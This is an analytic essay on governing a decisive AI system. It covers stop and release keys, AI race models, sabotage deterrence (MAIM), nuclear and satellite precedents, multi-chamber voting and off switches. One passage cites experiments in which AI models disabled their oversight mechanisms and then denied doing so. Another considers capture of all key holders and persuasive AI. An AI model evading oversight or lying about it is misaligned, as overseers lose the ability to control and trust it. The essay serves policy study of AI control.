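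The key holders could offer an excluded state benefits for not building its own system. If medicines, cheap AI services and a share of the profits raise its position to 30, and it would lose them by building, then building is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 39%. Many middling powers would probably take that offer. But a state with an 80% chance would still build unless the benefits raised its position to 67. It would be unlikely to believe a promise that large without some power to enforce it, which is a reason to offer that state a key.

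Benefits also deter only attempts that the key holders can detect. If a state could build its own system in secret and keep its benefits if it failed, it would need only a 21% chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile. If theft costs 3 and nobody traces a failed attempt, it would be worth trying at any chance of success above about 4%.

The most important omission from this comparison is fear of domination. Being an outsider is worth 10 only if the key holders leave the state alone. If the state expects them to overthrow its government, being an outsider might be worth −50, and a one-in-ten chance of success is then enough to justify building. Offering the same benefits as before, worth 20, raises the required chance to 23%. But if the state thinks it has only an even chance of receiving them, the required chance falls to one in six, the same as with no fear and no benefits. Fear also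 makes sabotage attractive, even though the saboteur gains no system.

Key holders would therefore need to make their restraint believable as well as their generosity. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers technical ways for the United States to do this, such as building weapons that work only within a set area. This limit is easier to verify than a promise never to strike first, because the weapon only has to establish where it is. A more speculative idea is to make American AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure degrade automatically if there is credible evidence that the United States has broken a promise. Because the United States could train new systems without this mechanism, detecting such a system would also trigger the degradation. Outsiders would still have to find a secret project, and a decisive system might help its owner remove the mechanism first.

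### More teams, more danger

The comparison treats each state's choice separately, but one state's decision to build affects the others' choices. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models this as a race between teams that can gain speed by giving up safety.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins and that team's AI works, the losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

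When no team knows its own capability or any other team's, each cuts safety until the extra chance of winning no longer justifies the extra risk. With n teams and enmity e, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that figure is 1 or more. If μ and enmity are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose full safety, while five still run a 60% risk.

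Excluding a capable state from control of a decisive AI system can make the race to build one more dangerous, because that state may join the race as another team and be more hostile to the others. Sharing the system's benefits with excluded states reduces this hostility by making it less bad to lose. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a model of this kind of race to study a promise by developers to share extremely large profits.

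More teams can sometimes lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, only the weaker ones take risks, and when capability matters a great deal, extra teams make it less likely that a weak one wins. At an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five.

More surprisingly, knowledge can increase the danger. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if both teams can see each other's capability. This may not count against letting rivals inspect each other's laboratories, because inspections are mainly useful for enforcing agreements, which teams in the model cannot make. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

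*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that players may race however large the shared catastrophe is, if the winner gains enough over second place. A state that expects its rival to go ahead anyway cannot avoid the disaster by holding back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues, however, that racing is not in a state's interest, partly because it makes the state's opponents more likely to race. That objection also applies to an exclusive coalition, which could provoke the rival project it was trying to outrun.

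### The threat of sabotage

A state that is losing the race can also try to stop the leader. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang predicted that great powers would do this. They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state refrains from bidding for dominance because it expects its rivals to wreck the project before it succeeds.

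Excluded states could sabotage an AI project by quietly corrupting a training run, launching cyberattacks or firing missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that such attacks are practical because frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have poor security, and the chip supply chain is fragile. They suggest that the clearest trigger would be fully autonomous AI research. States would begin with mild interference as a warning and escalate only if it failed, while negotiating inspections that could eventually replace spying.

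In effect, MAIM gives a stop key to every state that can disable the data centres, whether or not it is on the roster. The key is crude because using it could start a war.

Critics doubt that the standoff would be stable. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack, as Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. The threat of retaliation may also deter sabotage. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

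Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, adds that governments could easily misread what they see. A stockpile of chips might be for ordinary cloud computing, and an important new algorithm might be invisible from outside. American officials admitted surprise at the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, even though it was a commercial product rather than a military secret.

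Sabotage may also fail to stop a project. David Abecassis's essay for MIRI, *Refining MAIM*, notes that developers can restore the last good version of a model after an attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both sides' AI projects without halting either. The essay also finds the plan circular, because states would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but would need inspections to know when to carry it out.

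Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from the race and would exist without their proposals. They expect autonomous research to take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. Threats can also work without an exact trigger, as the American threat to answer cyberattacks does. They make a persuasive case that excluded powers would consider sabotage, but a much weaker one that this would produce stability. If sabotage delays a project by months, the delay is valuable if governments use it to negotiate. Otherwise, the attacked country is likely to resume its work in a better-protected building, with more reason to fear its rival.

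Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, published an early critique of MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Mazarr repeats this argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes while making their own societies harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want the United States to prepare to survive the transition whoever leads it. Both plans make sense if AI advantages arrive gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects, but they offer little protection from a system that can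 overrule everyone.

Mazarr also reports that, by most accounts, Chinese officials do not expect a sudden strategic defeat. That might explain why Beijing has not attacked American data centres, but their view might change if Washington and its allies founded a project intended to become decisive. Russia could be a more immediate danger to such a project. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI programme might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. A larger share of the benefits would do little to reassure the Russian government if it expected to be overthrown.

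### Bombs built outside the club

Nuclear weapons are the best historical test, because they also threatened to leave outsiders at the mercy of whoever had them. *A Cold War Model for AI* (Hendrycks and Schmidt, 2025) points out that the American monopoly lasted only four years. Klaus Fuchs and other spies helped end it by giving Moscow details of the American design. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki.

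Congress ended nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. It tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and its success in building these weapons led Washington to agree the following year to share designs again.

France began secret preparations for a nuclear bomb in late 1954 and tested one in February 1960. The Suez crisis of 1956, when the United States forced Britain and France to abandon an invasion of Egypt, deepened French doubts about relying on American protection. When President Kennedy later offered France Polaris missiles within a NATO arrangement, de Gaulle refused, because by then he preferred an independent force to a share in someone else's.

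China started its nuclear programme in January 1955, during a crisis over Taiwan in which American leaders had openly discussed using nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union promised in 1957 to supply a sample bomb but withdrew the promise in 1959, and China tested its own bomb in October 1964. Before the test, American officials considered attacking the programme and raised the idea with the Soviet Union, but Khrushchev was not interested and President Johnson's advisers decided against a unilateral strike. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, but Iraq then enlarged its secret weapons programme, which ended only after a war and years of inspections. These cases suggest that governments often hesitate to sabotage a rival's programme, and that a single attack may not be enough to end it.

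The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, is the most successful attempt to persuade outsiders not to acquire a weapon that others already have. It recognises only the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear powers. The other members promise not to acquire one and to accept inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will negotiate towards disarmament. In 1963 Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today.

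The benefits offered by the Non-Proliferation Treaty were probably not the main reason states went without nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could have built bombs but had American protection. South Korea began a secret programme in the early 1970s, when it doubted that protection, and abandoned the programme under American pressure. American guarantees eased the fear of attack, which cheap reactors could not do. India stayed outside the treaty and made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Sharing dangerous technology as a reward can therefore help an outsider build what the reward was meant to prevent. In a similar bargain over AI, medicines and access to restricted models would be safer rewards than model weights.

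The nuclear bargain was also easier to accept because countries without bombs could play two rival superpowers off against each other. A single decisive system would remove that option.

### Satellites and space stations

The Soviet rival to Intelsat was much less serious. The Soviet Union had communications satellites from April 1965, the same month as Intelsat's first launch, and in 1971 it founded Intersputnik with eight allied countries. Every member had one vote, which made Intersputnik formally fairer than Intelsat. But it remained small, because most countries wanted a network that could reach the rest of the world. The Soviet Union joined Intelsat in 1991. Exclusion had done it little harm, because telephone calls through Intelsat did not threaten its survival.

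Intelsat's members produced a more important rival, the Ariane rocket. European governments decided to build it in 1973 because the United States would not guarantee to launch European satellites that might compete with Intelsat. Ariane first flew in December 1979 and later took about half of the commercial launch market.

China's BeiDou navigation system suggests that sharing a technology's benefits may not stop excluded states from building their own. China approved BeiDou in 1994, although anybody could already use the civilian signal of the American Global Positioning System (GPS) for free. The Chinese army could not depend on a signal that the United States might switch off or degrade in a war. China joined Europe's rival project, Galileo, in 2003, but the Europeans kept it out of the most sensitive work, and it invested in a worldwide BeiDou. The system covered the Asia-Pacific region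 by the end of 2012 and the world by 2020. America's European allies also thought free GPS was not enough and built Galileo.

China's space station is weaker evidence. The United States and its partners never admitted China to the International Space Station, and in 2011 Congress barred NASA from working with China without special permission. China completed its own station in 2022. But in 1992 it had approved a programme leading to one, so exclusion gave it another reason to pursue a plan it already had.

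| Rival system | Decision to build | First success | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | 1945 (as top priority) | 1949 | 4 years |
| British atomic bomb | 1947 | 1952 | 6 years |
| French atomic bomb | 1954 | 1960 | 5 years |
| Chinese atomic bomb | 1955 | 1964 | 10 years |
| Ariane rocket | 1973 | 1979 | 6 years |
| BeiDou, regional service | 1994 | 2012 | 18 years |
| Chinese space station | 1992 | 2022 | 30 years |

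Serious rivals tended to appear when a government with enough industry depended on foreigners for something it considered vital, especially its defence. Even the fastest took four years. An intelligence explosion might last only months, so a country that started from nothing after the key holders announced their project would probably finish too late. Only countries already near the frontier could build a rival in time. The others would have to steal the system, attack it or bargain.

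### How far behind the outsiders are

China is the only country outside the United States clearly near the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025, and never by less than four. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi-K3, whose weights anyone can download. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi-K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests Moonshot published and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12.

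Other measures showed the gap narrowing during 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the performance gap fell to 6% in June, after averaging 10–15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. These percentages compare scores, and a small difference in scores can still take months to close. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag might grow to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the answers of a rival's model).

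Chinese AI companies lack computing power more than they lack ideas. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. But Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of capable Chinese ones, so sabotaging or sanctioning one Chinese company would not stop the rest.

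Countries without a strong developer are closer to the frontier than they appear, because they can download open-weight models. The best of these trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. These countries still need chips to run many copies, and the supply of free models would end if developers stopped releasing them or governments blocked their release.

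A seven-month lag means a small gap in capability today, but it could mean a very large one during an intelligence explosion. If AI made research ten times faster, the leader would make nearly six years of ordinary progress in seven months. China would therefore have to catch up before the explosion starts, or act against the leader around that time. The key holders should negotiate with China while the gap is still small.

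### Machines, markets and territory

Several countries with no leading AI company could still make a project difficult. The chip supply depends on Taiwan's factories, on the Dutch company ASML, the only seller of the machines needed to print the finest circuits, and on South Korea, which makes much of the specialised memory. Japan and Germany supply materials and optical parts that manufacturers cannot easily replace.

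China has leverage over the same supply chain because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. In October 2025 it announced broad new controls on exporting them. Within weeks it suspended those controls for a year in a deal in which the United States suspended an expansion of its own export restrictions. An excluded state is more likely to respond first with this kind of bargaining than with a missile attack, which would do it far more harm.

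India, Brazil and the European Union can threaten to close large markets to a developer's products. That would cost the company money but would not switch off its system. Gulf states with cheap energy and ample capital can ask for influence in return for hosting data centres. Like Canada and Mongolia in Plan A, they could also cut the power, though a small state would have to consider how the United States might respond.

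Like the allies' hold over chips, this leverage weakens with time, because a market ban matters less to a project that no longer needs customers. Countries that want a key in return for their cooperation should therefore ask early. They should also ask together, since a developer can often replace one host or customer.

### Whom each group leaves out

This rough comparison counts the nine nuclear-armed states as capable, along with the five other states on which the chip supply most depends: Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The table counts the United States as included whenever it hosts the companies, because it could direct or seize them.

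| Who holds the keys | Nuclear-armed states left out | Chip suppliers left out | Total of 14 | Is China left out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 7 | 5 | 12 | No |
| Five permanent members of the Security Council | 4 | 5 | 9 | No |
| Nine founders of Intelsat for AGI | 7 | 1 | 8 | Yes |
| All UN members | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| American developers or their shareholders | 8 | 5 | 13 | Yes |
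| Citizens chosen worldwide | 9 | 5 | 14 | Yes |

Comparing the totals can be misleading because the states are not equally dangerous or hostile. The allied coalition excludes fewer capable states than the permanent five do, but those it excludes include China, the one most able to build a rival system, and Russia, which might attack. The club of two excludes twelve capable states, but none of them could soon build a comparable system alone. Its main risk is that the chip suppliers refuse to cooperate or that an excluded nuclear power commits sabotage.

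The UN leaves out only Taiwan, which is a problem because of Taiwan's chip factories. But China and the United States may barely count as included if each has only one of 193 votes.

Shareholders are a partial exception to their row, since a foreign government could buy shares and get a few votes. But BeiDou suggests that a government worried about its defence wants control as well as benefits, and the shares now on sale offer very little control.

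A citizens' assembly leaves out every government, so it would not put one state at the mercy of another's leaders. China's government might find that easier to accept than rule by the United States, but it would still want to know which country's soldiers guarded the data centres.

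## Combining groups: different holders for different decisions

Every group examined so far suits some decisions better than others. Developers can halt a system within seconds but have no mandate to choose its values. Citizens drawn by lot have a better claim to choose values but cannot diagnose a technical failure. Governments are used to deciding on the use of force, and would have to deal with any war that followed. Founders could therefore give each group the keys for the decisions it suits, instead of giving one group all of them.

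### Easy to stop, hard to release

One way to combine groups is to give stop keys to many holders but require broad agreement for a release. A small country may lack the expertise to direct a decisive system, but it can tell when the system is hurting it. Intelsat for AGI proposes giving all nine founders kill switches but requiring six to decrypt the weights.

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a plan published in 2026, would extend the idea to many more countries. A new international organisation would gather most of the world's advanced AI chips at a few secure sites and develop AI there. The organisation could punish a member by cutting off its access to models or, for the gravest violations, to chips. Harsher penalties would need more votes. Member states would hold remote off switches, and about 30% of them acting together could halt the machines even if the organisation objected.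 As a last resort, a state with missiles could destroy the sites, which would be far from cities for that reason.

The project would begin as a small coalition open to newcomers, perhaps Europe's largest economies or just Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. It would try to bring in the United States and China later. Because the off switch requires a fixed 30% of members, a halt would be very easy to trigger while the coalition is small and quite hard once it is large. With three members, any one of them could halt everything. With ten members it would take three, and with 193 it would take 58.

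The plan for reaching this arrangement is less convincing than the arrangement itself. France and Britain would announce, in deliberately vague terms, what kinds of AI development abroad they would treat as a threat and how they might escalate, up to missile strikes. This is supposed to shock people in other countries into supporting cooperation. The plan's author is unsure whether it would do more good than harm. That doubt seems justified, because a vague threat against American data centres could start the conflict it was meant to prevent.

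A single switch may also not be enough to stop an AI system. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) identifies at least six points where an AI agent can be interrupted: the model, its connections to outside tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Different companies often control these points, and a halt at one can leave work running at another. Of the forty laws and other AI governance documents Perez surveyed, only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a halt, what to preserve or when to restart.

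The United States has already caused a halt without such rules. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not finish restoring access until 1 July. The host state thus has something close to a stop key. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open research questions which new institutions might run an international off switch and how to keep anyone from using it to seize power.

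### Several chambers and the Paris Call

A release could also require consent from several chambers, each with its own members and threshold. The Seabed Authority's chambers contain only states, but chambers could also represent other kinds of groups. The International Labour Organization has seated governments, employers and workers together since 1919, although their delegates vote in a single body. For a decisive AI system, the natural chambers would represent states, developers and citizens, because a proposal that benefits two of these groups may well harm the third.

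Only one government signed the White House accord, but several states signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security alongside companies. French President Emmanuel Macron launched the call on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, ten companies and four civil society groups as the first signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI.

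The developers promise to build mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They also promise to disclose known risks and, "where appropriate", to support testing by independent evaluators. Governments promise whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns. Both sides promise to develop shared evaluation methods and to warn each other about serious incidents.

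None of this lets one signatory stop another's model. Each developer decides when to use its own shutdown mechanism, and the text contains no votes, penalties or deadlines. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that it sets no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. The American absence is especially awkward because signatories promise to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and the main national authority for OpenAI and Anthropic is the US government. The Paris Call is still useful evidence that governments and companies can agree on a joint text, but it gives neither side a key, and citizens had no chamber of their own.

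### Authority that runs out

Founders who cannot agree on permanent rules can give somebody temporary authority. MacAskill's proposal for a global convention, part of Forethought's series on international AGI projects, is meant to produce the rules that follow. The United States would promise to pause frontier AI development for one month when AI crossed a threshold marking the start of an intelligence explosion. An expert panel would decide when that had happened, guided by technical benchmarks and measures of investment and economic growth.

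During the pause, the United States would host delegates from other countries that had also verifiably paused and had not stolen model weights. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital beings and the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. MacAskill expects the United States to keep the final say. The threshold would turn a gradual change into an event that politicians could respond to, and the delegates would have better AI help than negotiators have now.

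A month is very short for this. The San Francisco conference needed two months to finish the UN Charter, even starting from a draft the great powers had already agreed on. MacAskill hopes that a planned convention would encourage governments to do most of the drafting beforehand, and suggests extending the pause if they need longer. The expert panel would also be under great pressure over when to declare the threshold. If it did so too early, the delegates might not take the danger seriously, and if it waited too long, the United States might no longer need anyone's agreement. Forethought concedes that it is unclear whether enforcement would work.

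The treaty for Intelsat for AGI would also be temporary. Its members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The Forethought draft has no fallback if they miss this deadline, which could easily happen, since Intelsat's own interim terms lasted three years beyond their target.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends that a treaty restricting AI last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Finke acknowledges that with a fixed end date, developers who expect no renewal can spend the last months preparing to race, and lobbyists know exactly when to apply pressure.

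Permission to use a decisive system should expire unless renewed, but a limit on dangerous training, like the emergency restrictions in the MIRI draft, should stay in force until the parties agree to lift it. If extending Finke's treaty required every party's consent, one country that wanted to resume training could end the treaty by refusing.

### Seventy-two hours to disable a rival

Suppose the founders of a decisive system set up three chambers. One has fifteen governments, including the United States and China, and another has six developers. The third is a standing assembly of 100 citizens chosen by lot from around the world. The numbers below are illustrative.

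| | Disable a hostile AI project within 72 hours | Change what the system is aligned to |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 10 of 15 must agree | 12 of 15 must agree, twice |
| Developers | 4 of 6 must agree | No vote on values, but they check the retraining |
| Citizens | 67 of 100 must agree | 75 of 100 must agree, twice |
| Who can halt it | Any 4 governments, 2 developers or 25 citizens | The same |
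| If the citizens are silent | Only reversible steps, for seven days | The old alignment stays |

Suppose inspectors report that a company in a country outside the governments' chamber has stolen model weights and is about to start an intelligence explosion. A government asks to use the decisive system to disable the company's data centre within 72 hours. All three chambers receive the evidence at the same time, and inspectors from rival states spend the first day checking it. They should not rely on the decisive system to check the evidence, because Perez recounts that AI models in experiments have disabled their oversight mechanisms and then denied doing so.

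The developers judge whether the system can carry out the attack without damaging anything else. They also have something to gain from approving it, since the target is a competitor, which is one reason to require the other chambers' consent. The governments consider whether the attack could start a war, and the citizens consider whether the danger justifies the harm. If one of the fifteen governments were sheltering the company, that government could argue its case but not vote. The United States and China might refuse to join on those terms.

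If all three chambers agree, the system acts under an order that expires after a week. But if each chamber independently approved 90% of justified requests, all three would agree on only 73% of them.

The stop keys make approval even harder. When an operation has to finish within 72 hours, even a short halt can work as a veto. Since any four governments can halt it, the operation needs at least twelve that will not object, along with five developers and 76 citizens. The founders could avoid this by allowing each chamber's members one six-hour halt, which only a majority of that chamber could extend.

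The citizens' chamber is the most likely to miss the deadline. Anyone who wanted a release could cut the assembly's communications if silence counted as consent, and the hostile company could cut them to prevent a release if silence counted as refusal. A compromise would let twelve governments and five developers approve reversible steps, such as cutting the data centre's power and network links. Those steps would end after seven days unless the citizens confirmed them, and the citizens could block them altogether by voting against them.

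Engineers working for the inspectors could make the technical judgement if the developers were silent. But if the governments were silent, the system should do nothing, because otherwise companies and private citizens could start a war that no government had approved.

### Changing the system's values

Now suppose a government wants to change the system's alignment so that it will help with mass surveillance, which it currently refuses to do. The decision isn't urgent, so the governments and citizens vote twice, a year apart, and a newly drawn assembly casts the citizens' second vote. This makes it harder to push the change through during a panic or by bribing the members of one assembly.

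The developers have no mandate to choose the values, but they can test whether the retraining follows the approved text and whether anyone has added a secret loyalty. If they find a fault or do not reply, the retraining cannot go ahead until independent engineers have examined it. Any group with a stop key can also suspend the work while inspectors investigate a complaint.

Silence from the governments or the citizens counts as refusal, which leaves the old alignment in place. That would be dangerous if the old alignment were the problem. In that case the key holders could halt the system first and then repair the alignment without rushing, provided that no rival was close behind.

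### Blackmail and accidental halts

Every extra stop key adds a risk that someone will halt the system by mistake or demand something for leaving it on. If each of 193 states could stop it alone and had a 1% chance a year of doing so needlessly, the chance of at least one needless halt a year would be about 86%. Requiring several holders to act together reduces this risk. Keeping halts short also makes blackmail less effective, since few governments would concede much to avoid losing six hours. The rules could also bar the same holders from calling another halt on the same grounds.

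Too few halts may be as dangerous as too many. Perez writes that Washington's transit authority, fearing pranksters, did not put up prominent signs for its escalators' stop buttons until an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Perez's analysis of 1,213 incidents of AI harm found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of them. Two language models classified the incidents. Most were unlike a struggle over a decisive system, so they are better evidence about neglect than about blackmail.

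A halt can also do damage if the system is running hospitals or power grids. Operators of chemical plants shut them down in a fixed order because a sudden stop can cause an explosion. The key holders could rehearse a similar orderly shutdown and keep an immediate cut-off for cases where waiting would be worse.

### When a rival is close behind

A pause could determine who ends up with the leading system. If AI made Chinese research ten times faster while American research was paused, China would close its seven-month gap in about three weeks. The United States would then lose its lead during MacAskill's one-month pause unless China paused too.

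The best protection is to make halts mutual, as MacAskill tries to do by admitting only countries that have paused. Stop keys that covered both countries' data centres would be more reliable than a promise. If no key covers the rival's data centres, the holders could stop only the activity that alarmed them and keep the system's defences running. False evidence at the right moment might still change the outcome, so a long halt should need the consent of some holders who would suffer if the rival won.

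### One captor for every chamber

Three chambers offer much less protection if the same people can capture all of them. If each had an independent 5% chance of capture, the chance of all three being captured would be 1 in 8,000. A 1% chance of a single event that captured them all would raise that chance to about 1 in 100.

The host state is the most obvious threat. It could pressure developers under its laws, governments that depend on its army, and an assembly that meets on its territory. The founders can reduce this risk by including developers and governments from outside the host state's alliances and holding the assembly in a neutral country. The chambers also need separate AI advisers, as any key holders do. Separate advisers would not stop an AI that could persuade almost anyone, but such an AI would be at least as dangerous to a single group of key holders.

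### Rulers who stay on

Ancient Rome appointed dictators for up to six months to deal with emergencies, and for about three centuries they gave up power as expected. Then Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Both had soldiers who were more loyal to them than to the republic. An interim government with a decisive system might not need soldiers, so it could more easily stay in power past its term.

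The best reply is to use Bostrom's scheme, so that the machines stop unless key holders outside the interim government keep sending them signed messages, and to give that government no power to change the mechanism. Naming its successor in advance would also keep it from claiming that nobody is ready to take over. The founders should test all this before the system is decisive, by deliberately letting the interim government's authority lapse and checking that the machines stop.
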